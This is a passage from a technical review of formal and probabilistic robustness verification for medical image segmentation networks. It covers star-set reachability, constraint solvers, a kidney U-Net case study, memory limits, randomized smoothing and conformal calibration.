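A much faster estimate uses only the range of each variable and ignores the conditions that link them. For the value 4 + α − β from the U-Net example, α lies between −2 and 2 and β between 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1 to 6, whereas linear programs find 2 to 5. *NNV* (2020), which describes the tool's first version, uses such estimates to reduce the number of linear programs. If the estimated range lies entirely above or below zero, it is enough to determine whether the ReLU is active, so the approximate star method solves linear programs only for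 the remaining ReLUs.

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) goes further and lets the user choose what percentage of these linear programs to solve. The remaining ReLUs get a triangle based on the quick estimate. In NNV, a relaxation factor of 0 means solving all the linear programs, and a factor of 1 means solving none. VeriVITAL's tutorial *Semantic Segmentation* uses 0.5 for a network that labels several handwritten digits in one image.

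A wider range makes the triangle larger. For an input between −1 and 1, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.5 when the input is 0. If that range is overestimated as −2 to 2, the triangle allows up to 1 and has four times the area. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) points out that the relaxed set always contains the approximate star set, which contains the exact one. A proof at any factor therefore also holds for the exact set, and a higher factor only makes an "unknown" result more likely. It is reasonable to try a high factor first and lower it only if the proof fails.

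The time saving is greatest in networks where ReLU layers take up most of the verification time. Tran and colleagues (2021) report a significant reduction for such networks, including classifiers. They also found that segmentation networks with average pooling, upsampling convolutions and few ReLU layers were accurate and easier to verify. A hospital that wants proofs would benefit from considering these design choices before training a network.

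### Constraint solvers and branch and bound

Stuart and Duggirala divide verification tools into those that compute an explicit set of outputs, such as NNV, and those that treat the question as constraints to solve. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) divides the constraint solvers further into SMT and mixed-integer methods.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines logical reasoning with arithmetic. Marabou belongs to this family. For the two-voxel network, its task would be to find values that satisfy all of these conditions:

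- 0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.6 and 0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6
- y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- c − y1 − y2 ≤ 0

Any solution is a counterexample, as with a VNN-LIB query. Marabou starts with the linear conditions and splits on the sign of a ReLU's input only when necessary.

A mixed-integer program represents the same choice with a variable z that may only be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with input x between l and u, the conditions are

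y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u z, y ≤ x − l (1 − z)

The conditions force y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. If z may take any value between 0 and 1, they become exactly the triangle, which the solver uses to compute its first bound before it starts to fix the values of z.

Branch and bound alternates between bounding and splitting, as in the proof for c = 0.25. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with the CROWN method. Where a formula needs a lower limit on an undecided ReLU, y ≥ λx is valid for any slope λ between 0 and 1, and the tool searches for the slopes, called α, that give the highest bound. It also searches for additional weights, called β, that include the sign conditions from the splits in the bound. Both searches run on graphics processors, which makes the tool much faster than solving a linear program for each ReLU.

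All of these methods combine relaxation with case splitting, and some tools belong to more than one family. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes nnenum, which passes star sets through the network and also uses several coarser representations, yet remains complete.

For medical segmentation, the types of network and input that a tool supports can matter more than its method. Stuart and Duggirala could not get α,β-CROWN to run on their 3D U-Net, and the tool's developers confirmed that they had not tested it on three-dimensional inputs. A VNN-LIB property file alone cannot express beam hardening, as Stuart and Duggirala argue, because one variable has to change many voxels together. An extra layer in front of the network, like the one for the bias field, avoids this problem if the tool supports that layer.

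### From the output set to the forbidden overlap

After the last layer, every logit at every voxel is a linear formula in the star set's variables. The simplest check compares the computed ranges of the logits, but it can miss a valid proof. Suppose that at one critical voxel the logits are

- brainstem: 1.5 + α
- background: 1.5 − α
- tumour: 1

with α between −1 and 1. The brainstem and background logits both range from 0.5 to 2.5, so either can be lower than the tumour's. But they are never both lower, because one rises as the other falls.

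One linear program finds the lowest value of the lead over the target at a voxel v. It minimises a new variable s under the star set's own limits and the conditions

s ≥ z_k(v) − z_t(v) for every label k ≠ t

In the example, these are s ≥ 0.5 + α and s ≥ 0.5 − α. The minimum is s = 0.5 at α = 0, so the network can never label this voxel as tumour. CROWN bounds one linear formula at a time, but it can reach the same result because the largest difference is at least the average of 0.5 + α and 0.5 − α, which is 0.5.

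The verifier repeats this only for the voxels of the critical structure C. If every minimum is positive, the constraint holds for the whole perturbation set. For a brainstem of 25,000 voxels in a scan of a million, this means solving 25,000 linear programs. The proof doesn't depend on the labels at the tumour's outer edge far from the brainstem, where slight changes to the scan often change them. Restricting the check to C reduces the work mainly in this last step, because the logits in C depend on a large part of the scan, and the verifier still has to process much of it in the earlier layers.

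If the minimum at some voxel is zero or negative, the conclusion depends on whether the star set is exact or approximate. VeriVITAL describes the equivalent check of whether the output set intersects the set of violations. With the exact method, an intersection means that a counterexample exists. With the approximate method, the result is "unknown". However, if the target has the highest logit at a voxel of C throughout the approximate set, it also has the highest logit there for every real scan in the perturbation set, so every such scan is a counterexample.

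### Label stability and forbidden overlap

Studies of segmentation networks usually prove a different property, label stability. A voxel's label is stable if every scan in the perturbation set gives it the same label as the original scan. A voxel is undecided if its computed output range allows more than one label. Pal, Lee and Johnson, in *Benchmark*, sort pixels into robust, non-robust and unknown. Stuart and Duggirala make a similar division and call a voxel "unstable" when it is undecided between kidney and background.

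Stability can prove the forbidden-overlap constraint if two conditions hold:

1. Every voxel of C has a stable label over the perturbation set.
2. The mask of the original scan has no target voxel in C.

For any scan in the set and any voxel v in C, the first condition implies that v has the same label as in the original mask, and the second implies that this label is some k other than the target t. If the proof of stability showed that k's logit is strictly the highest, then z_k is greater than z_t at v, as the constraint requires.

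The second condition takes only one run of the network to check, but the proof fails without it. For example, a network that labels part of the brainstem as tumour on the original scan and on every altered version is stable but always violates the constraint.

With three or more labels, a voxel can be unstable without ever becoming tumour. In the example with logits 1.5 + α, 1.5 − α and 1, the label changes from background to brainstem as α rises past zero, but it is never tumour. Such voxels are likely to be common at the surface of the brainstem, where the correct label changes from brainstem to background. In a roughly round structure of 25,000 voxels of one cubic millimetre each, about 4,000 voxels lie within a millimetre of the surface. A verifier that requires all of them to be stable may fail to prove a constraint that holds, so it should bound the lead over the target directly.

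With only two labels, target and everything else, the converse does hold if the original mask is clean. The constraint then requires every voxel of C to keep its original label, "everything else", for every scan in the set. For a network that separates only kidney from background, proving that the labels are stable throughout C is therefore equivalent to proving that the kidney label stays out of C.

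A published stability percentage is not enough to apply this argument. Pal and colleagues define robustness value as the share of all pixels that are provably robust. A value of 99% on a million-voxel scan leaves 10,000 voxels without a proof, and all of them could lie in the brainstem. To prove that the constraint holds, a study has to report which voxels are stable, or at least whether every voxel of C is among them.

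## What has been proved about medical networks, and where does the computation stop?

The most detailed verification results for a 3D medical segmentation network come from Stuart and Duggirala's kidney study. On scans shrunk to 32 voxels per side, they proved that nearly every voxel keeps the same label under every perturbation in some narrowly defined sets. For larger sets, the computation used up a week of computing time or ran out of memory.

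### A kidney network at 32 × 32 × 32

Stuart and Duggirala trained a U-Net on 30 cases from KiTS, a public collection of kidney scans. They reduced each scan from 128 to 32 voxels per side, so one voxel replaces 64. If a scan is 400 mm wide, each voxel is 12.5 mm wide, too coarse to express a 3 mm safety distance. The network labels each voxel as kidney or background and has about 460,000 ReLUs. The paper reports the final training loss (below 0.001 in the text, below 0.01 in the abstract) but no Dice score, so it is unclear how well the network outlines kidneys in new patients.

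They analysed three scans, numbered 35 to 37, under three types of change. Brightness runs from 0 to 255.

- **Darkening** changes every voxel brighter than a threshold. A parameter ε sets how far each one may vary.
- **Beam hardening** darkens the centre of one or more layers, with the effect tapering to zero at the edges.
- **A patch** replaces a small block of voxels with values between 100 and 102.

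The study counts a voxel as fragile if its label on some altered scan differs from its label on the original. Fragility is the number of fragile voxels divided by the number of kidney voxels in the original mask. Most of a scan is background, so dividing by all voxels would make any change look small. In scan 36, for example, 42 voxels are 0.13% of the scan but more than a quarter of the kidney.

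The table lists selected runs. A direction is one of the weighted images that make up a star set, and nearly every undecided ReLU adds one.

| Scan | Change | Directions at start | Directions at end | Labels changed | Labels undecided | Fragility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Darkening above 240, ε = 0.015 | 1 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 min |
| 36 | Darkening above 200, ε = 0.015 | 6 | 518 | 5 | 0 | 0.03 | 14 h 47 min |
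| 35 | Darkening above 128, ε = 0.005 | 50 | 1,016 | 41 | 1 | 0.25 | 35 h 20 min |
| 37 | Beam hardening by 50 to 51, one layer | 1 | 837 | 25 | 0 | 0.33 | 15 h 12 min |
| 36 | Beam hardening by 50 to 51, one layer | 1 | 1,278 | 27 | 1 | 0.19 | 83 h 31 min |
| 36 | Patch, 3 × 3 × 3 | 3 | 1,118 | 39 | 3 | 0.28 | 159 h 7 min |

Of 38 runs, 31 finished, the fastest in 44 minutes. All three runs with a 5 × 5 × 5 patch reached the one-week limit, as did the run that darkened scan 35 above 128 with ε = 0.01. The other three ran out of memory on a computer with 256 GB. These were the beam-hardening runs in which the drop at the centre could range from 50 to 150 and affected several layers.

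Each finished run left at most three of the 32,768 labels undecided. The approximation of the ReLUs was therefore tight enough for these sets, and the limits were time and memory. A run is slow even when little changes, because it solves two linear programs per ReLU, about 920,000 in all. The fastest run solved roughly 350 per second. Using a graphics card and 32 processor cores cut the total time for eleven test runs by a factor of 10.8, and the time for the slowest fell from 38 hours to 2.

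Beam hardening in a single layer changed labels in several layers, so a verifier can't ignore changes outside the critical structure.

Some of the printed numbers are inconsistent. For the patch on scan 36, the table lists 39 changed labels and 126 kidney voxels, which would give a fragility of at least 0.31 instead of 0.28. The kidney count should be the same in every row for one scan, but for scan 36 it ranges from 125 to 152. Adding the three undecided labels to the 39 and dividing by 152 gives 0.28, so the column may show how many kidney voxels remain after the change. A 3 × 3 × 3 patch has 27 voxels, and letting each vary independently would take 27 directions, but the table lists three, so the voxels presumably changed in groups.

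### The original scan is outside the set

Stuart and Duggirala call the changed labels "provably misclassified", meaning that the network gives the voxel the wrong label on every scan in the perturbation set. If the set included the original scan, a voxel could be undecided but could not be proved to have changed, because it has its original label in that scan's segmentation.

The definitions show that the original scan is missing from the sets of altered scans. Beam hardening by 50 to 51 darkens the centre of every scan in its set by at least 50 units, about a fifth of the brightness range. The patch sets its voxels to between 100 and 102, whatever they were before.

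The paper's wording for darkening doesn't match its worked example. The text describes reducing the intensity "by a factor of [0, ε]", which suggests that with ε = 0.005 a voxel at 200 could fall no lower than 199. But the example puts this voxel between 0 and 1, which is almost black. The description of the star set matches the example, since it sets every voxel above the threshold to zero and then adds a small amount back. The results also fit the example, because darkening produced provably changed labels. A range of 199 to 200 would include the original scan, whose labels are unchanged, so no change could be proved for the whole range.

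The darkening results therefore describe how a network behaves when its brightest input voxels are erased, with slight uncertainty about how black they are. According to the abstract, altering less than 3% of voxels can change the labels of up to 20%. The alterations to those voxels are large, though readers could easily mistake them for faint noise. One layer of a 32 × 32 × 32 scan contains 1,024 voxels, or 3.1%, so the 3% figure is plausible for beam hardening.

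Finding the changed labels takes very little computation, because running the network on any one scan in the set would reveal all of them. The long computation is useful because it proves that other voxels keep their original label for every combination of values in the set. For the patch on scan 36, it proved this for 32,726 voxels.

To include the original scan, the input set would have to let the beam-hardening drop range from 0 to 51 instead of 50 to 51. The set would still be one-dimensional, but a range 51 times as wide would leave many more ReLUs undecided. The runs with a drop of 50 to 150 show what can happen with a wider range, although they also darkened more layers.

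### How close this comes to a forbidden overlap

In three of the 31 finished runs, no label changed and none was undecided. All three runs darkened voxels above a threshold of 240 in scan 36, and only one voxel was that bright. With only two labels, this proves the forbidden-overlap constraint for any neighbouring organ with no kidney voxels in the original mask. But the proof covers a very small set of inputs, because one voxel varies between 0 and at most about 4 while the rest of the scan stays fixed.

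The other finished runs may also satisfy such a constraint. A kidney voxel that becomes background doesn't violate it, and neither does a new kidney voxel outside the critical structure. Stuart and Duggirala published images showing where the changed and undecided voxels are, so someone with a contour of the liver or spine could check. They did not check because their goal was to measure how stable the labels are.

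The same is true of the verification studies on handwritten digits described below. They prove that labels stay the same, but none names a critical structure or proves that a label stays out of one.

### Digits, videos and brain lesions

Tran and colleagues reported in a 2021 study that nobody had yet considered robustness verification for segmentation networks. They measured the share of pixels whose labels they could prove robust, along with a version of IoU that counts only robust labels. One of their datasets was M2NIST, in which each image contains up to three handwritten digits on a plain background.

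Pal and colleagues later built a benchmark from five of these networks and three new ones. The images measure 28 by 28 or 64 by 84 pixels, and the networks' mean IoU ranges from 0.62 to 0.87 even though the digits never overlap. In a sample experiment, they tested three networks on 100 images of single digits and allowed between one and five bright pixels to darken by one brightness level out of 255. On average, more than 783.8 of the 784 pixels provably kept their labels.

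That result says little about larger changes, since a difference of one level in five pixels is invisible.

Pal and colleagues intended their benchmark for the annual verification contest and wrote its properties in the VNN-LIB format. But their example sets limits on the share of robust pixels and on the robust IoU. Neither is an output of the network, so a verifier that reads only the declared inputs and outputs can't check these limits. The contest included segmentation in 2022, with the simplified U-Nets for cars, whose images had 1,457 pixels. A 32 × 32 × 32 scan has 22 times as many points.

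For 3D data, Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV3's VolumeStar on four-frame videos of handwritten digits, using a network that gives each video one label. Every pixel in every frame could change independently by up to 1, 2 or 3 brightness levels out of 255. At each limit, NNV3 proved that the label stays the same for 7 of 10 videos, in about 36 seconds per video. It could not decide the other three because the computed output set was too large.

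Independent changes to every pixel are a more demanding test than one dark voxel, and these sets include the original video. But a classifier makes one decision per input, while a segmentation network makes one per voxel. Tumlin and colleagues say VolumeStar also suits medical volumes, but they didn't evaluate it on any. For medical segmentation, they use a probabilistic method on chest X-rays because they consider exact verification infeasible there.

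A group at Vanderbilt University, where NNV is developed, has also worked on 3D brain MRI. In *FMitF*, a poster for a research meeting, Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024) report verifying networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions. They claim worst-case guarantees under several kinds of changes to the scan. The poster gives no scan sizes, run times or percentages of proved voxels, so the work can't be compared with the kidney study.

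In the poster, Johnson and colleagues also claim the first formal verification of medical image segmentation. A year later, Stuart and Duggirala claimed more broadly that theirs was the first paper to verify the robustness of any neural network on medical imaging data. That claim is too broad, because the 2021 work on bias fields had already analysed classifiers with datasets that include MRI scans. For segmentation, Johnson and colleagues announced their work earlier, but Stuart and Duggirala published a method and numbers that others can check.

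### A prohibition proved on sixteen numbers

One medical study proved that a network never makes a forbidden choice, but the network steers an instrument instead of labeling a scan. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for a robotic endoscope in a simulated colon in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*. An endoscope that pushes straight into the colon wall can perforate it. The wall looks bright when the camera is close because it reflects the endoscope's light.

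Corsi and colleagues divide the camera image into a 4-by-4 grid and give the controller network only the average brightness of each square, scaled from 0 to 1. From these 16 numbers, the network chooses one of five actions: turn up, down, left or right, or keep going straight.

There are four safety properties, one for each direction. Under the property for "up", the network must not choose "up" when brightness is between 0.8 and 1 in every square along the top edge and between 0 and 0.6 in every other square. It may choose any other action. The forbidden-overlap constraint has the same form at one voxel, where the network may choose any label except the target.

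Corsi and colleagues trained 5,000 controllers and selected the best 300 for each of two training methods. Standard training gave a small penalty for touching the wall, and constrained training also set a limit on wall contact. The verifier VeriNet then checked all four properties on every selected controller.

| Forbidden action | Standard controllers that violate it | Constrained controllers that violate it |
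|---|---|---|
| Up | 300 of 300 | 221 of 300 |
| Down | 246 of 300 | 198 of 300 |
| Left | 80 of 300 | 53 of 300 |
| Right | 167 of 300 | 161 of 300 |

Only three of the 600 controllers satisfied all four properties, and all three came from constrained training. Controllers from both training methods reached the end of the colon in every test, so success at the task did not reveal these violations. In one case, the verifier found an input that caused a violation but differed from a safe input by only 0.18 in a single square.

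These proofs cover every input that fits a described situation, not just small changes to one image. The property for "up" holds for every combination of 16 brightness values within the stated ranges, including combinations that did not appear in training. This is possible because the network has only 16 inputs, so 16 pairs of limits are enough to define "the top of the image is bright".

The same simplification leaves gaps in the proof. The proof doesn't apply if one of the top squares has a brightness of 0.7, and it doesn't show that brightness is a reliable sign of the wall. Corsi and colleagues had not yet tested the controllers on a real robot or with different lighting, and they left fluids, polyps and movements of the colon for future work.

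A segmentation network has to locate a boundary, so the scan can't be shrunk to 16 averages. The prohibition would also have to hold at every critical voxel, which for a brainstem of 25,000 voxels means 25,000 forbidden choices instead of four.

### Where the memory goes

The star set for independent noise needs one direction per voxel, and each direction is an image as large as the scan. For a scan with N voxels and 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each, storing all of them requires

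N × N × 4 bytes

| Voxels per side | N | One direction | One direction per voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32,768 | 131 kB | 4.3 GB |
| 128 | 2,097,152 | 8.4 MB | 17.6 TB |
| 512 | 134,217,728 | 537 MB | 72,000 TB |

Doubling the side length multiplies the memory by 64. Going from 32 to 128 voxels per side therefore multiplies it by 4,096, and going from 128 to 512 does so again.

The table covers only one channel, which is one of the images that a layer computes side by side. A U-Net layer often has 32 or more. With 32 channels at full resolution, the 32-voxel scan would take 137 GB, more than half the memory on Stuart and Duggirala's computer, and the 128-voxel scan would take 563 TB.

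These figures are for software that stores every number, including zeros. At the start, each direction is zero everywhere except at one voxel, so storing the whole image wastes memory. *StarV* (2025), by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a verification tool that stores only the nonzero entries. On VGG16, a large image classifier, the tool needed at most 39 MB for an image with 20 changeable pixels, compared with 590 MB for ordinary star sets.

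With this format, StarV proved in just over two hours that VGG16 keeps its label when 3,000 pixels may each change by up to a thousandth of one brightness level. NNV ran out of memory when only 200 pixels could change, and α,β-CROWN didn't finish within twelve hours. Because the changes are so small, the result shows that StarV can handle many changing pixels at once but provides very little evidence that the classifier is robust. StarV also supports segmentation networks, but its published experiments cover classifiers, networks for sequences, and controllers.

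Sparse storage helps less as the calculation moves through a network, because each convolution spreads a direction over more voxels. A 3 × 3 × 3 convolution spreads one nonzero voxel to 27. After five layers, the direction can cover 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 voxels, and after fifteen it can cover 29,791, which is 91% of a 32 × 32 × 32 scan. Downsampling makes directions spread faster, so in a U-Net most of them are likely to fill the whole image well before the last layer.

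Perturbation sets with few parameters avoid this problem at first. The 64 directions of a cubic bias field in 3D take only 537 MB per channel at 128 voxels per side. But undecided ReLUs add more directions. In the kidney study, the beam-hardening set began with one direction and ended with as many as 1,278. If that number grew in proportion to the size of the scan, a version with 128 voxels per side would end with about 82,000 directions, which would take nearly 700 GB per channel. Stuart and Duggirala estimate that reaching 512 voxels per side requires methods at least a thousand times as efficient.

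Larger outputs also require more computation. VeriVITAL calls full analysis "extremely expensive" for a 128 × 128 image with 11 labels, for which the network produces 180,224 logits. For a 128 × 128 × 128 scan with three labels, it would produce 6.3 million.

### Undecided ReLUs and worst-case hardness

An exact verifier splits each undecided ReLU into two cases, so the roughly 1,000 undecided ReLUs in the larger kidney runs could produce 2^1,000 cases. More memory would not solve this problem. Stuart and Duggirala used only the approximate method.

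No clever algorithm is likely to remove this growth in every case, because some forbidden-overlap constraints are logic puzzles in disguise. Take a puzzle with several yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses such as "a, or not b, or c". A solution has to make at least one part of every clause true. Give each variable a voxel with a brightness x_i between 0 and 1, and write s_j for the sum of the parts of clause j. For the clause above, s = a + (1 − b) + c. Now build a network whose overlap margin, at a single critical voxel, is

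M = Σ_j ReLU(1 − s_j) + Σ_i min(x_i, 1 − x_i)

The second sum is zero only if every brightness is exactly 0 or 1. In that case, the first sum is zero only if every clause has at least one true part. M is never negative, and it equals zero, which violates the constraint, exactly when the puzzle has a solution. With two variables and the clauses "a or b" and "not a or not b", the scan (1, 0) gives M = 0 and is a counterexample. Adding the clauses "a or not b" and "not a or b" leaves the puzzle with no solution, so the constraint holds for every scan.

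The minimum can be built from a ReLU, so this is an ordinary small network. A verifier that could quickly decide every forbidden-overlap constraint could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle. Nobody knows a method that does this, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In technical terms, the search for a counterexample is NP-complete.

This applies to the worst case. A trained U-Net isn't built to encode a puzzle, and the kidney results show that almost everything can be decided when the sets are narrow. But difficult cases also occur in practice. Tumlin and colleagues ran NNV3 on 40 properties of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with a limit of 15 minutes per property.

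| Method | Proved | Violation found | Unknown | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star sets | 17 | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Approximate star sets | 19 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Relaxed star sets, factor 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 34 | 0 |

The approximate method proved more properties than the exact one because it always finished, in less than a second on average. The relaxed method was two to three times as fast as the approximate one but failed to prove nearly all of the properties that method had proved. On another set of 50 properties in the same study, however, the relaxed method proved 32, as many as each of the other two. The precision needed for a proof varies a lot between networks, so a hospital can't assume that a setting that worked for one will work for another.

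Tighter approximations could raise the computational limit. *ATKVerifier*, accepted at CAV 2026, a leading verification conference, proposes new constraints for segmentation networks. Better constraints leave fewer ReLUs and voxels undecided, but each remaining direction still takes as much memory as before.

### Designs the tools don't support

A verifier can't analyse even a small network if it doesn't support the network's layers. Tumlin and colleagues compare NNV3 with fifteen other entries in a table of verification tools. Only two of the fifteen support segmentation networks, one of them partly, and none supports 3D data. The table isn't exhaustive, since Stuart and Duggirala's program processes 3D scans, but there are few tools to choose from.

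NNV3 doesn't support attention layers, which many recent segmentation networks use. An attention layer computes how strongly each part of the scan should influence every other part by multiplying numbers that both depend on the scan, so the result is not linear in the star set's variables. For example, (1 + α)(1 − α) equals 1 − α², which no star set can represent exactly. The layer then applies a softmax, which needs its own approximation. Tumlin and colleagues have started work on networks with attention layers.

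Stuart and Duggirala adapted the network to the verification method by removing pooling and using only ReLU activations. A clinic that bought a finished product couldn't do this, because changing the design means training a new network, and a proof about the new network wouldn't apply to the one it bought.

### Building the bound into the network

A network can also be trained so that a proof doesn't require sets. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) describe segmentation networks with a built-in Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. They report competitive accuracy on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

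The idea carries over directly to the overlap margin. Suppose that no voxel's lead over the target can change by more than L times the distance between two scans. The smallest lead can't change by more than that either, so for every altered scan x′,

M(x′) ≥ M(x) − L · distance(x, x′)

The constraint therefore holds for every scan whose distance from the original is less than M(x)/L. Computing M(x) takes one run of the network, so neither the memory nor the number of undecided ReLUs matters.

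If distance is measured as the usual straight-line distance, the guarantee is more useful for small local changes than for noise across the whole scan or a change in overall brightness, because small changes at many voxels add up to a large distance. A change of ε at every one of a million voxels has a distance of 1,000ε. With a margin of 0.2 and L = 1, the proof therefore covers a change of less than 0.0002 per voxel, or 0.02% of the brightness range, when all million voxels change, and almost 0.2 when only one does.

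The limit on L also restricts what the network can learn, because a small change in brightness is sometimes the only visible difference between tumour and healthy tissue. Tests on street scenes can't show whether such a network can outline tumours accurately enough for treatment.

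## What can be guaranteed when an exact proof is out of reach?

Two sampling methods work on segmentation networks that are too large for star sets or constraint solvers. Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a majority vote over noisy copies of the scan and computes how much the scan can change without changing the vote. Conformal reachability keeps the original network and uses random scans from the perturbation set to estimate a range that contains almost all of its outputs. Both methods only need to run the network, so they work regardless of its layers or how many ReLUs are undecided. But because they rely on random samples, each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

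### A majority vote under noise

A smoothed network runs the original network on many copies of a scan, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every voxel, and gives each voxel the label predicted most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the method for classifiers in 2019.

Suppose a label would win a share p of the votes if there were unlimited copies, with p above one half. An attacker then changes the scan by a straight-line distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves by d but keeps its shape, so it still overlaps with the old cloud, and this limits how many votes the label can lose. In the worst case, its share falls to

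Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The worst case occurs when a flat boundary separates the copies that vote for the label from the others and the attacker moves the scan straight towards it. The label keeps its majority as long as d is smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25, this radius is 0.32 for a label with 90% of the votes, 0.17 for one with 75%, and zero for one with 50%.

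Fischer, Baader and Vechev extended the method to segmentation in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021). In almost every scan, the vote is close at some voxels, usually along the edge of an organ, so certifying every voxel would make the common radius practically zero. Their algorithm, SegCertify, abstains at these voxels. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the rule: a voxel receives its winning label if that label's share of the vote exceeds a threshold τ, and is marked "abstain" otherwise. All certified voxels then have the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ).

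The algorithm has to infer from a limited number of votes whether a label's true share exceeds τ. With τ = 0.75 and 100 votes, 89 votes for a label are enough for 99.9% confidence at a single pixel, because a label with a true share of 75% or less gets that many at most 0.04% of the time. But a 512 × 512 image has 262,144 pixels, so at that rate about a hundred could pass by chance. Dividing the permitted error of 0.1% by the number of pixels raises the requirement to 97 votes. SegCertify uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which tests the clearest votes first and relaxes the requirement slightly as pixels pass. The certificates for the pixels that pass then all hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence.

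The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* points out that covering the original network would require σ = 0, which shrinks the radius to zero. A clinic that wants the guarantee must therefore use the vote as its segmentation and run the network about a hundred times per scan.

### Certified scores on X-rays and skin lesions

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) applied smoothing to medical segmentation a year before the poster on multiple sclerosis lesions. It used three collections of chest X-rays (247, 138 and 662 images), 2,694 photographs of skin lesions and 612 colonoscopy images, and reserved a fifth of each dataset for testing.

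Most segmentation networks fail under heavy noise, so Laousy and colleagues first passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model trained to remove noise from everyday photographs. At step t, such a model is trained on images scaled by √α_t with noise of variance 1 − α_t. They chose the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals σ², scaled the noisy copy to match, and removed the noise in a single step, which gave better results than removing it gradually. The guarantee covers the diffusion model and the segmentation network together, and neither needs retraining.

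The table shows their certified Dice scores for ResUNet++ on the collection with three outlined structures, computed with τ = 0.75 and 100 votes per image.

| Noise σ | Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The clavicles are small and thin, and their scores fall steeply because removing the noise also removes fine detail. The same could happen to a small critical structure. The score also doesn't account for abstentions, so it should be read together with the abstention rate, which rose from 0.05 to 0.12 as the noise increased. The column is labeled as a percentage, but the values are presumably fractions, which would mean 5 to 12% of pixels.

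Like the Lipschitz guarantee, these radii cover only tiny changes when every pixel changes. On a 512-by-512 image with brightness from 0 to 1, the largest radius, 0.67, covers a change of 0.0013 at every pixel, or a third of one level on a 0-to-255 scale. If only 100 pixels change, it covers 0.067 at each, or 17 levels.

On skin lesions, the certified Dice scores at the three radii were 0.85, 0.83 and 0.77 with the diffusion model, and 0.79, 0.41 and 0.00 for SegCertify without it. This comparison gives the new method an advantage at the higher noise levels, because the networks used with SegCertify had been trained only with noise of 0.25. The diffusion model also doesn't work well with every network. On the largest X-ray collection, DeepLabV2's score fell from 0.80 at the smallest radius to 0.04 at the largest, where a U-Net still scored 0.89.

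*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces abstentions by certifying a coarser label where the vote on the exact label is too close. This suits constraints that forbid overlap between structures. If 55% of the votes at a voxel are for brainstem and 45% are for background, SegCertify abstains, but every vote supports the coarser label "not target".

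Medical research on smoothing has since moved on to other tasks. *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, 2026) applies it to models that combine images and text, and *CalCErt* (2026) certifies whether a classifier's confidence scores stay reliable under attack. Slides from ANITI (2026), an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, describe smoothing as the only existing way to certify pixel labels in large networks, but too slow for real-life use. A hundred runs per image would be too slow for a car's camera, but a delay of a few minutes is usually acceptable in radiotherapy planning.

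### A range for almost all outputs

Conformal reachability starts from a probability distribution over the perturbation set, such as a brightness shift drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The basic version then works as follows:

1. Draw a few thousand scans from the distribution and run the network on them. For each logit k, record its average c_k and its largest distance from that average, w_k.
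2. Draw m new scans, called calibration scans, and run the network on these too.
3. Give each calibration scan a score, which is the largest value of |y_k − c_k| / w_k over all its logits y_k.
4. Sort the scores and take a high one, such as the second largest, as the threshold T.
5. Let the output set contain every output in which each logit k lies within T · w_k of c_k.

A new scan's output is in this set exactly when its score is at most T. The guarantee has two levels, coverage and confidence. Coverage is the share of scans from the distribution whose outputs are in the set. Confidence is the probability that the calibration scans yield a set with at least the guaranteed coverage.

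*Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) uses the same kind of calibration to limit the share of a lesion that the network misses in new patients. It calibrates on scans from other patients, with lesions already outlined, whereas conformal reachability covers altered versions of one scan and needs no outlines.

### Where the figure of 9,230 samples comes from

Suppose we want 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence, and the threshold T is the second-largest of m scores. Let q be the score that 99.9% of scans from the distribution do not exceed. The set has enough coverage if T is at least q. It falls short only if at most one of the m scores is above q. Each score is above q with probability 0.001, independently of the others, so the binomial formula gives

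P(coverage too low) = 0.999^m + m · 0.001 · 0.999^(m−1)

The first term is the probability that no score is above q, and the second is the probability that exactly one is. For m = 9,230, they are 0.0000976 and 0.0009018, which add up to 0.0009994. For m = 9,229, the sum is 0.0010003, just over the permitted 0.001. The smallest sufficient m is therefore 9,230, as Tumlin and colleagues give for NNV3 at this coverage and confidence.

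The formula depends only on how the scores rank, not on the network or the shape of the score distribution. Using the largest score as the threshold would reduce the number of samples needed to 6,905, but one extreme scan could then make the whole set much wider. VeriVITAL's *Conformal Prediction Setup* lists 99% as NNV's default for both coverage and confidence. By the same formula, 662 samples are enough for these defaults.

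### One guarantee for all voxels

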